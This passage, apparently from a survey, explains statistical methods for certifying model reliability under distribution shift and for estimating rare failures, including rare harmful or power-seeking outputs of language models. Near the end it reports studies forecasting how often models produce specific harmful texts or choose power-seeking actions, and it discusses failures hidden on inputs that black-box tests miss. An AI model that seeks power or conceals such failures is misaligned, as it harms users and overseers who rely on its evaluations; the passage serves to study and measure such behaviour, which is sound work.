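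Gui and colleagues exclude many implausible shifts with an *isotonic constraint*, which requires the density ratio to rise with some known quantity. For example, the evaluator may use unlabeled patients from the new hospital to estimate the density ratio. The estimate may be too inaccurate for importance weighting but still show correctly which kinds of patients become more common. The evaluator then allows only shifts in the ball whose density ratio never decreases as the estimate increases.

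Imposing this constraint directly would be difficult, but Gui and colleagues prove that an evaluator can get the same result by changing the losses:

1. Sort the tested patients by their estimated density ratio.
2. Fit the losses with *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest sequence that never decreases. Wherever the losses fall as the ratio rises, it replaces neighboring values with their average.
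3. Apply the ordinary dual formula to the fitted losses.

Suppose the model errs on 13% of children and 3% of adults at the first hospital, for an average risk of 4%. The estimate correctly shows that children are more common at the second hospital. Reweighting can then depend only on age group. A KL radius of 0.51 allows at most 50% children, so the worst-case risk is 8% instead of 35%. If the model did worse on adults than on children, isotonic regression would give everyone a fitted risk of 4%, and the worst case would equal the average.

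The constraint also makes estimation easier. With a single estimated density ratio and a cap on the true ratio, the error shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Without the constraint, noise in the individual losses can be mistaken for real differences in risk when using the standard estimate, and Gui and colleagues construct an example in which the resulting error does not shrink to zero as n grows. If the evaluator knows only that the density ratio rises with each of d ≥ 2 features, the guaranteed rate slows to n^(−1/d). For five features and ε = 0.05, that means on the order of 3.2 million tests, ignoring constants.

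One experiment used white wines to build prediction intervals for quality scores and tested them on red wines, aiming to cover 90% of the true scores. The density ratio was estimated from only 50 wines of each color. Both ordinary intervals and intervals weighted by the estimated ratio covered too few of the red wines' scores. With an unconstrained KL ball, coverage approached 100% at radii below 0.1, and the intervals were very wide. The isotonic version reached about 90% coverage with much narrower intervals, and its results depended less on the radius.

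The guarantee depends on the ranking being correct. If the new hospital also has more patients of a kind the estimate ranks low, the true shift can lie outside the constrained family. Gui and colleagues give a bound for approximately correct rankings, but the evaluator still needs some evidence that the ranking is close to correct.

### The smallest shift that breaks the model

An evaluator who can't choose a radius may still be able to name an unacceptable risk. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's *stability* as the smallest KL divergence at which some shift raises its expected loss to a threshold y. This turns the earlier question around, much as the certificate of robustness did for the worst share of a population. The dual formula needs a search over only one number:

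stability = the maximum over λ of { λy − ln E[exp(λL)] }

The smallest harmful shift multiplies each patient's probability by a factor proportional to exp(λL), so it favors patients with high losses. With a threshold of 20%, the stability is 0.18 for a model with a 4% error rate and 0.43 for a model with a 1% error rate. Both are below 0.51, the distance between the two hospitals, so a shift of that size could push either model's error rate past 20%. It may not do so if it doesn't favor patients with high losses.

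Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on scheduling policies for a simulated queue with three types of jobs. One policy was learned through deep reinforcement learning. Another was a simple rule that multiplies how fast a waiting job's cost is rising by how quickly the server handles that type of job, then serves the job with the highest result. They set the threshold at about twice the learned policy's average cost.

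| Policy | Average cost | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 1,869 | 0.225 |
| Simple rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| First come, first served | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The learned policy had the lowest average cost, but the simple rule was slightly more stable, and the difference in stability grew at higher thresholds. When Namkoong and colleagues simulated five changes in the arrival and service rates, such as a sudden surge in demand, the simple rule held up better. The stability estimates used only data from before the changes.

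Rare events still increase the number of tests needed when we report stability instead of worst-case risk. For losses with no upper limit and a tail that falls roughly as exp(−σt), Namkoong and colleagues prove that the best possible error with n tests shrinks as n^(−α/(σy)) once the threshold y is above 2α/σ, where α is between ½ and 1 and describes the shape of the tail. In this range, doubling y roughly squares the number of tests needed for the same accuracy. The usual 1/√n rate applies when y is below 2α/σ.

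Certifying a larger KL radius also takes many more tests when the model makes no errors. For a threshold of 20%, 59 tests without an error rule out an error rate above 5% and so certify a stability of at least 0.14, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 0.05% takes 5,990 tests without an error and certifies a stability of at least 1.02, with the same confidence. About a hundred times as many tests therefore raise the certified KL radius by less than 0.9.

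Like Gui and colleagues, Namkoong and colleagues restricted the allowed shifts in some applications. They studied models that predict whether a low-income person in the United States has recently visited a doctor, using survey data from 2015. Two models had almost the same accuracy in 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. To measure the models' stability, they allowed shifts only in a few variables, such as employment, education and Medicaid enrollment, and estimated each model's conditional risk given those variables with a separate regression.

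Such restrictions make the allowed shifts more realistic, but they can't extend the measure to cases that the test population never produces, because any shift that includes such cases has infinite KL divergence. A model tested on one type of scanner can therefore have high stability and still fail at a hospital that uses another type.

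## Environments that were never tested

Developers also deploy models in hospitals that the test data don't cover, such as one with a new type of scanner. To make a claim about these untested hospitals, an evaluator needs an assumption that connects them to the tested ones. The evaluator can assume that the tested hospitals are a random sample of all hospitals, or that a known causal mechanism generates the differences between hospitals.

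(The worked examples and short derivations, including the 59-environment rule and the budgets based on it, are again calculations for this topic unless the text names a source.)

### Why the worst case is out of reach

Suppose the evaluator draws N hospitals at random and learns the model's exact risk in each. If one kind of hospital has frequency p, the sample contains none of that kind with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1% and N = 100, that probability is 90%. The evaluator needs 2,995 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one of that kind, and about 30,000 if p is 0.01%.

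Suppose one model has a 4% risk everywhere, and a second is identical except that it always errs in the rare kind of hospital. Their worst-case risks are 4% and 100%. By the same argument as for the rare scanner fault in the previous section, for at least one of the two models, any estimate is off by at least 48 points with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. No number of tested hospitals is therefore enough.

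Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) note in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* that the problem is impossible to solve without restrictions on how environments may differ. Excluding environments with probability zero doesn't help, because every other environment still counts toward the maximum risk, however rare.

### A quantile instead of the maximum

Eastwood and colleagues assume that tested and future environments are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. The *quantile risk* at *a* is then the lowest level that the model's risk exceeds in no more than a fraction *a* of environments. It is the median risk at *a* = ½ and approaches the worst case as *a* approaches zero. (Their α is 1 − *a*.)

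The quantile risk differs from CVaR, which averages the risk over the worst environments. If a model's error rate is 4% at 99 hospitals and 40% at one, the quantile risk at a = 5% is 4%, while the CVaR is 11.2%. The quantile risk would still be 4% if the model erred on every patient at that last hospital.

Suppose the evaluator draws 59 hospitals at random and the risk is at most 10% in all of them. If more than 5% of all hospitals had a higher risk, each draw would avoid them with probability below 95%, and all 59 draws would do so with probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.85%. So the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is above 10% in at most 5% of hospitals. This is the same calculation as for 59 error-free tests, with hospitals in place of patients. In general, the number of hospitals is

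N = ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − a))

At δ = 0.05 this is close to 3/a, so a claim about all but 1% of hospitals requires a sample of 299. The sample size doesn't depend on how many hospitals the country has. The evaluator doesn't have to fix the 10% limit in advance, because the same argument works with the highest of the 59 risks as the limit. If the limit is fixed and the evaluator wants to allow one hospital in the sample to exceed it, the sample has to grow to 93.

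An evaluator can also estimate the whole distribution of risks across hospitals. The *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality*, which Eastwood and colleagues use in their proof, guarantees with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2Nη²) that the observed share of hospitals with risk above a given level is within η of the true share, at every level simultaneously. The formula is the same as Hoeffding's, so 738 hospitals are enough for η = δ = 0.05.

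The five points here are a share of hospitals, not a difference in risk. If 4.9% of hospitals have a risk of 40% and the rest have a risk of 4%, the quantile risk at a = 5% is 4%. If the share is 5.1% instead, the quantile risk is 40%. Eastwood and colleagues therefore compare the estimate with the true quantile at a slightly larger share.

The theorem covers every model in a class at once because it is used for training. Its constants are loose. Even if its factor for the richness of the class were 1, the theorem would require about 130,000 environments for an accuracy of five points at δ = 0.05.

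### More hospitals or more patients

So far the evaluator has known each hospital's exact risk. With a finite number of tests in each, error comes both from which hospitals were drawn and from estimating the risk within each one. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) accounts for both in a simple way, using half the failure allowance for the draw of environments and splitting the other half equally among the sampled environments to cover errors within each.

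For one fixed model, with a = 5% and ε = δ = 0.05, the evaluator needs 72 hospitals with 1,594 tests each, or 114,768 tests in total. The evaluator can then claim that at most 5% of hospitals have a risk more than five percentage points above the highest observed error rate.

A direct argument needs only a third as many tests. Each random draw has at least a 5% chance of selecting a hospital at or above the quantile risk. With 600 tests at that hospital, the observed rate has at most a 5% chance of being more than five percentage points too low. Each draw therefore has at least a 4.75% chance of producing an observed rate no more than five points below the quantile risk, so 62 hospitals, or 37,200 tests, are enough for 95% confidence that at least one does. A union bound is unnecessary because overestimates at other hospitals only make the claim more conservative.

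The evaluator could spend the same 37,200 tests on 248 hospitals with 150 tests each. The claim would then cover all but 1.3% of hospitals, though with a margin of ten points instead of five. More tests per hospital can't make up for too few hospitals. Even if the evaluator knew the exact risk in ten hospitals, the claim would still have to allow for a higher risk in up to 26% of all hospitals.

The best split also depends on the cost of adding a hospital. Suppose the model makes no errors in testing, and the evaluator wants to claim that at most 5% of hospitals have a risk above 5%. A hospital above that limit passes n tests with probability below 0.95ⁿ, so N must be large enough that

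( 1 − 0.05 · (1 − 0.95ⁿ) )ᴺ ≤ 0.05

| Tests per hospital (n) | Hospitals (N) | Total tests | Cost if adding a hospital costs as much as 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,197 | 1,197 | 120,897 |
| 14 | 116 | 1,624 | 13,224 |
| 43 | 66 | 2,838 | 9,438 |
| 59 | 62 | 3,658 | 9,858 |
| 149 | 59 | 8,791 | 14,691 |

If adding a hospital takes no extra resources, the evaluator should test one patient in each. If adding a hospital takes as many resources as 100 tests, testing 43 patients in each of 66 hospitals uses the fewest resources overall.

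Published benchmarks often have too few environments or too few tests in each. Eastwood and colleagues report risks at the 99% quantile for a wildlife dataset with 48 test cameras. A random sample of 48 has a 38% chance of including any of the worst 1% of cameras. Their molecular dataset has 43,793 test environments, but these average only 3.6 samples each. On that dataset, ordinary training and their method had almost the same average loss, 0.051 and 0.053. The highest loss in any environment was 16.04 for ordinary training and 7.16 for their method. With so few samples, one difficult molecule could account for an environment's high loss.

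For training, Eastwood and colleagues smooth the measured risks into a continuous curve that extends beyond the highest one. The curve's shape beyond that point depends on the smoothing method, so the extension can't replace data from more environments.

### Getting a random sample

Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that environments are rarely independent draws in practice, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest selecting 100 US hospitals at random, training a model on their data and then deploying it in all US hospitals.

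If the evaluator selects hospitals individually from a complete list, the 59-environment rule holds even when many of them use the same supplier. The rule can fail if the evaluator recruits whole hospital chains. In the extreme case, where all hospitals in a chain have the same risk, 59 hospitals from six chains provide only six independent draws, and the evaluator has to allow for a higher risk in up to 39% of chains. Hospitals that refuse to take part cause a different problem, because they may differ from those that agree.

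The sample also represents only the hospitals on the list at the time of the draw. Eastwood and colleagues note that their procedure is vulnerable to new hospitals.

### Choosing a model for unseen environments

The 59-environment rule assumes that the developer chose the model without using the 59 hospitals. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 models, each of which is unacceptable in its own random 10% of hospitals. A single model has a 0.2% chance of being acceptable in all 59, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is. A developer who guards against this with a union bound over the models needs 194 hospitals instead of 59.

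The union bound doesn't work for an infinite class of models, so *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) replaces it with the *domain shattering dimension*. The learner in this paper has to do well in new environments drawn from the same distribution as those that supply data, while multi-distribution learning covers only the environments that supply data.

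The definition uses a risk limit and a margin. A class of models shatters a set of environments if, however we divide the set into two groups, some model in the class has a risk below the limit by more than the margin in every environment in the first group, and above the limit in every environment in the second. The dimension D is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

The learner draws N environments and picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk on them. Dwork and colleagues assume that some model in the class is below the limit in every environment, with a little more than the margin to spare. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model exceeds the limit in at most a share of environments on the order of

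( D · log²N + log(1/δ) ) / N

Minimizing average risk could pick a model that exceeds the risk limit in some environments. In one example, the limit is 30%. One model has a risk of 30% in every environment, while another has 0% in half of them and 50% in the other half. The second model has the lower average, 25%, but only the first stays within the limit everywhere.

The lower bound matches the upper bound except for a factor of log²N, but it applies to a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter limit. Some extension of the family is necessary because, if no two environments share any inputs, a learner who knows the family can work out the best model for each in advance without sampling any of them.

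D is at most on the order of the VC dimension times the logarithm of one over the margin. It can be far smaller when the environments are alike. If each model's risk varies by at most the margin from one environment to another, D is at most 1, however complex the models are.

For a single fixed model, D is 0, because one model can't be both below and above the limit in the same environment. The bound then reduces to log(1/δ)/N, which is the 59-environment rule up to constants. So the number of hospitals needed to evaluate a finished model doesn't depend on the model's complexity, provided none of those hospitals were used to choose the model.

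The result doesn't bound the worst case, since the model may still fail completely in a small share of environments. It also gives no practical sample size for learning, because the constants are unspecified and Dwork and colleagues say that D is generally difficult to compute.

### Extrapolating from a causal mechanism

Random sampling gives no information about a hospital that opens next year with new equipment. The evaluator may still be able to predict the model's risk there by making assumptions about how hospitals differ. A *structural equation model* describes each variable as a function of its causes plus noise. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, use a linear version:

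inputs = shift + noise
outcome = b\* · inputs + further noise

The environments differ only in the distribution of the shift. They share the same true coefficients b\* and the same noise distribution. The two noise terms may be correlated, for example because an unrecorded illness affects both the inputs and the outcome. The tested model predicts the outcome as b · inputs, and its loss is the squared error, which can exceed 1.

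The model's error is (b\* − b) · shift plus noise that has the same distribution in every environment. Since the shift is independent of the noise, the risk for a single input is

R₀ + (b\* − b)² · (mean square of the shift)

where R₀ is the risk without a shift. The risk therefore rises in a straight line as the mean square increases, and two measurements determine that line. If R₁ is the risk in one shifted environment, the worst-case risk over all shifts with a mean square up to g times as large is

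R₀ + g · (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose a model predicts the right drug dose from a lab value. Its mean squared error is 4 at a reference hospital and 5 at a hospital whose lab device reads one unit too high. If devices can be off by up to three units in either direction, the mean square of the offset is up to nine times as large, so the worst-case risk is 4 + 9 · 1 = 13. This claim covers infinitely many shifts, although the evaluator has tested only two hospitals. The evaluator can check it at a third hospital, where the error should be 8 if the device reads two units too high.

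Extrapolating also magnifies sampling error. The estimate equals 9R₁ − 8R₀, so if both measured risks have the same standard error, the estimate's standard error is about 12 times as large. Matching the accuracy of a single measured risk would take 145 times as many tests at each hospital.

Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, extend the formula to several shifted environments, shifts in the outcome itself and random coefficients. They allow shifts up to g times as strong, in mean square, as any weighted combination of the measured shifts whose squared weights sum to 1. Their formula replaces R₁ with the highest risk among the shifted environments.

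This formula omits correlation between the shifts, so it can give too low a risk when they are correlated. If two hospitals' devices both read one unit too high, a combination with weights of 0.71 each gives a shift of 1.41 units, whose square is twice the mean square of the two hospitals' shifts. With g = 9, the worst-case risk is then 22 instead of 13.

### Shifts in a new direction

Suppose the dosing model also uses body temperature, and the next hospital has a different thermometer. If temperature readings did not shift between the tested hospitals, the data don't determine the true temperature coefficient, because the unrecorded illness could explain part of the relation between temperature and dose. Kostin and colleagues call the worst-case risk *partially identified* in such cases, meaning the data narrow it only to a range.

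They prove that a shift in one new direction can add up to

g′ · ( C + |b| )²

to the worst-case risk. Here g′ is the largest mean square of the new shift, b is the model's coefficient for the new direction and C is the largest size the true coefficient could have. The two sizes add up because the true coefficient could have the opposite sign to the model's. If b = 1, C = 3 and g′ = 1, the extra risk is up to 16. The data are then compatible with any worst-case risk from 13 to 29. If nothing limits the true coefficient, there is no upper limit on the risk.

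More tests at the same hospitals can't narrow this range, but testing at a hospital with a shifted thermometer can. A hospital that shifts its readings by a fixed amount reveals at most one new direction, so if ten inputs can all shift, the evaluator needs at least ten shifted hospitals and one reference hospital. Fewer may be enough if the shifts vary within a hospital.

When the new shift is large enough, the best linear model gives no weight to inputs in the new direction. It still has an extra risk of g′C², because the outcome depends on those inputs.

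Kostin and colleagues also tested prediction methods on gene activity in single cells. They predicted each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three was knocked out. When the test data contained only that knockout, anchor regression and DRIG, which are designed for shifts seen in training, predicted best. When a third of the test data came from other knockouts, both did worse than ordinary least squares. An evaluator who had tested only the knockout seen in training would have wrongly ranked both methods above least squares for data that included new knockouts.

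## Failures on single inputs

Some claims allow almost no exceptions, such as the claim that a model adds any two numbers correctly. Each possible input is then a separate environment, and the claim is that the model fails on none of them, or on at most M. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one test per input is enough, without the 1/ε² repetitions needed for an estimate, and the difficulty is the number of inputs.

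(The worked examples and short derivations are again calculations for this topic unless the text names a source.)

### A failing interval among a trillion sums

Suppose a model adds two whole numbers between 0 and 1,048,575. Each number takes 20 bits, so an input has n = 40 bits and there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs. The evaluator can choose any inputs to test and wants to know how many the model gets wrong, to within M = 1,000.

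Theorem 3.10 of Wu and colleagues gives a condition under which this is impossible. If the number of tests T satisfies

T · (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/4

then no evaluator can come within M of the true number of failures with probability at least 2/3 for every model. This holds even if the evaluator chooses tests at random or based on earlier results. With n = 40 and M = 1,000, the theorem rules out every budget up to 137 million tests.

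The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on 2M + 1 = 2,001 consecutive inputs at a random position. For example, the second model might fail whenever the first number is 381,204 and the second is between 500,000 and 502,000. The argument has three steps:

1. As long as every answer is correct, the evaluator has no reason to treat the two models differently and runs the same tests on both. The list of tests therefore doesn't depend on where the interval is.
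2. Each test falls in at most 2,001 of the possible intervals. The chance that T tests hit the interval is therefore at most about T · (2M + 1)/2ⁿ, which is 18% for 100 million tests.
3. If no test hits it, the evaluator sees only correct answers and reports the same number for both models. A report of 1,000 or less is wrong for the second model, which has 2,001 failures. A report above 1,000 is wrong for the perfect model.

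If a fair coin decides which model the evaluator gets, the evaluator is wrong at least half of the remaining 82% of the time, or 41%. At the theorem's limit, the published figure is 3/8, which is still above the allowed 1/3. (The proof divides by 2ⁿ in step 2, although there are only 2ⁿ − 2M possible positions. With the exact count, the error probability can be slightly lower than 3/8 but stays above 1/3.)

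Claiming that the model never fails means claiming that M = 0. If the model fails on a single, randomly placed sum, an evaluator who tests T different sums will miss it with probability 1 − T/2⁴⁰. Keeping that probability below 5% requires testing more than 95% of all sums. The number of tests needed is proportional to the number of environments, as it is for hospitals that have nothing in common.

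### Why simplicity doesn't help

An unrestricted model can do anything on untested inputs, so Wu and colleagues prove the theorem for simple models. They consider functions computable by a small *Boolean circuit*, which is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n bits into one. An output of 1 marks a failure.

A circuit can recognize the failing interval just by comparing the input with the interval's two ends. Each comparison takes about one gate per bit, so about 80 gates are enough for n = 40. This check would make a correct adding circuit only slightly larger.

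The right-or-wrong results of 100 million tests give very little information about the interval's position, even though the position takes only 40 bits to write down. This is because almost every test has the same result for almost every position.

Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, including transformers, but don't prove any. Their theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees only the model's answers. Someone who could read the circuit might find the two comparisons. But for circuits in general, deciding from the wiring whether any input produces a 1 is the *satisfiability problem*, and nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it.

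### The exception of parity functions

A *parity function* takes a fixed subset of the n bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of bits in that subset are 1. Wu and colleagues point out that a few random tests are enough if the evaluator knows that both the correct rule and the model are parity functions.

If the two use different selections, some bit is in only one of the selections. Flipping this bit changes one output but not the other, so the model is right on exactly one of any two inputs that differ only in this bit. It therefore fails on exactly half of all inputs. Five random tests detect a wrong model with probability 97%, whether n is 40 or 4,000.

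Parity functions are easy to test because every wrong one fails on a large share of inputs. Simplicity alone would not be enough, since small circuits can compute parity functions but can also compute a version that fails only on one interval of inputs. In general, if every wrong model in a class fails on at least a share γ of inputs, about ln(1/δ)/γ random tests without an error are enough to rule out a wrong model with confidence 1 − δ. The 59 tests in the first section used this kind of assumption with γ = 5%.

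The evaluator has to learn from something other than the tests, such as the program's code, that the model belongs to the class, because a parity function with a failing interval would almost certainly pass the same five tests.

### A bound on the frequency of failure

Without such knowledge, the same calculation still gives an upper bound on how often a model fails. If a model makes no errors in T random tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/T. For 100 million tested sums, the bound is about three in 100 million, so about 33,000 of the 1.1 trillion sums could still fail.

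A low frequency can still mean many failures once people use the model often. If the model fails with probability p per use, the chance of at least one failure in N independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Ten thousand tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%, or 300 expected failures in a million uses. To claim with 95% confidence that a million uses have at least a 95% chance of producing no failures, the evaluator needs 58.4 million tests without a failure.

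A weaker guarantee requires fewer tests. Suppose the evaluator promises a million uses without a failure whenever all the tests are clean, and wants at most a 5% chance of making the promise and having it prove false. Seven million tests are then enough, because a model that fails often would probably fail a test, and one that fails very rarely would probably get through a million uses without failing. Under either guarantee, the evaluator has to run the model more often in testing than people will in use.

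*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that considers the harm of one crash greater than the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company has to show that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million test miles without a crash.

All these figures assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests, but a user who knows one failing sum can enter it every time.

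### Learning from weaker versions of a model

To measure such low frequencies with fewer tests, an evaluator has to assume something about how the model fails. Uesato and colleagues assume that earlier versions of an agent, saved during training, fail more often than the final version but in similar situations.

They studied agents in two simulations. One drives a car around a random track without hitting a wall, and the other keeps a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. The evaluator can choose the track or pose, but chance also affects what happens next. The method estimates the failure probability as follows:

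1. Use the training records to fit a predictor f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x. The predictor also takes into account how far training had progressed.
2. Draw a random starting condition and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again. The agent doesn't run in this step, so it takes very little computation.
3. Run the agent from the conditions kept, and count each failure as 1/√f(x).
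4. Average the results over all runs and multiply by the mean of √f(x) over random starting conditions.

This is importance weighting, as in the section on shared test inputs. As long as f stays above zero, a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

Suppose 1% of tracks are hard and the car crashes on them once in 100 runs, compared with once in a million runs on the other tracks. If the predictor is exact, keeping conditions in proportion to the square root of f puts about half the runs on hard tracks, and the evaluator needs about a 26th as many runs as with random testing. Keeping them in proportion to f would put 99% of the runs on hard tracks but require as many runs as random testing, because each rare crash on an easy track would get a very large weight.

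The table gives the median number of runs across five agents needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

| Task | Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure | Guided by the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the probability | Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
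| Estimate the probability | Guided by the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, it would take more than 300,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, which is more runs than the agent had in all of its training. The savings are much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the probability of failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

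Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the evaluator could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the evaluator could choose a version that was more than three times as reliable.

The method does badly when the predictor greatly underestimates the chance of failure in conditions where the agent does fail. The evaluator then almost never tests those conditions, and most estimates are too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs that random testing alone would need. The safeguard doesn't help with a failing interval that appears only in the final version, because the earlier versions contain no sign of it and random tests are unlikely to hit it.

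### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

An evaluator who can see inside a model may be able to estimate the probability of a failure without ever observing one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compare methods that do this with methods that search for failing inputs. (This is Gabriel Wu, not the Wu of Theorem 3.10.)

Wu and Hilton used small language models with one, two or four layers. Each input was a string of words or word fragments, called *tokens*, drawn independently from a known distribution. The task was to estimate how often the model ranked a particular token as the most likely next one. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and they measured them with 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. If the true probability is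 one in a million, that many random inputs have a 6% chance of producing the token at least once.

Two of the methods sample inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then correct for this with importance weights. Two others work with the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an answer. The better of these two, *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD), splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent.

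An evaluator who assumes the two parts are independent can combine any first part with any second, so the 65,536 activations give 4.3 billion combinations. If the token requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 1,000 inputs, about 66 activations have the first value and about 66 have the second. About 4,300 combinations then have both, so the estimate is one in a million even if no tested input produced the token. But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and if the two unusual values never occur together, the true probability is zero.

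Both importance-weighting methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than a simple normal approximation, which was hardly better than guessing the same number for every token. But many of the raw estimates were zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real model doesn't have.

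Wu and Hilton still consider activation-based methods promising, because importance weighting doesn't work when nobody can find a failing input. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of each code's probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the comparison with an error measure that accepts estimates of zero without that adjustment. The importance-weighting methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

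GA-AMLS breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations. In each round, it keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them and moves the copies at random. The estimated probability is the product of the shares kept in each round. If each round keeps half, reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 30 rounds.

When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. QLD did better on a measure that penalizes underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases, so the standard error is nearly half the probability.

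GA-AMLS moves activations according to a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to real activations. The fit can be wrong in the tails, and GA-AMLS may reach activations that no input can produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore call the estimates diagnostic evidence, not certification. Both papers study only single tokens and very small models.

Parulekar and Liu report that Angell and colleagues (2026) use importance weighting to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, with far fewer samples than simply rerunning the prompt would need. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the outputs of wide networks with random weights without sampling, and can do better than random sampling even for rare events, but their guarantees don't extend to trained language models.

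### Extrapolating from the highest measured risks

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) in effect treats each prompt as a separate environment, where the risk is the probability that the model's answer shows a given behavior. The paper measures this risk on a few hundred prompts and forecasts the highest risk among many more.

A prompt's risk p is more informative than a single safe answer. When the failure is one specific text, the evaluator can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so measuring a risk of one in a million doesn't require sampling a million answers.

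To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that in the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases linearly with that score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts this relationship for a broad class of distributions. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

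Suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a risk of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a risk of at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, while the share of prompts fell tenfold. If the line continues, −ln p falls by another third with each further factor of ten:

| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
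| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

Small risks can also add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure over all prompts.

In their main experiment, they used prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and forecast the probability of one specific harmful text for each. They measured the risk on 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the measured risks. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The log-normal curve, which depends mostly on typical prompts rather than extreme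 ones, was too low 72% of the time.

A specific text is only one of many ways to give the same information, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest risk would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

They also tested how often a model chose power-seeking and similar actions in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the instructions a developer gives the model. When no measured risk was above 50%, the forecast of the highest risk was off by 14 percentage points on average.

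Each forecast depends on only ten prompts, so it varies from sample to sample. In the example above, raising the second measured risk from 0.01% to 0.03% raises the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 6.1%. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had measured, and only for prompts from the same distribution. They note that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

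The straight line can also miss a separate cause of failure, such as a rare phrase on which the model always fails. As with the rare scanner fault earlier, a sample without the phrase doesn't reveal the problem, so the ten highest scores and the forecast are the same as for a model that doesn't have this problem.
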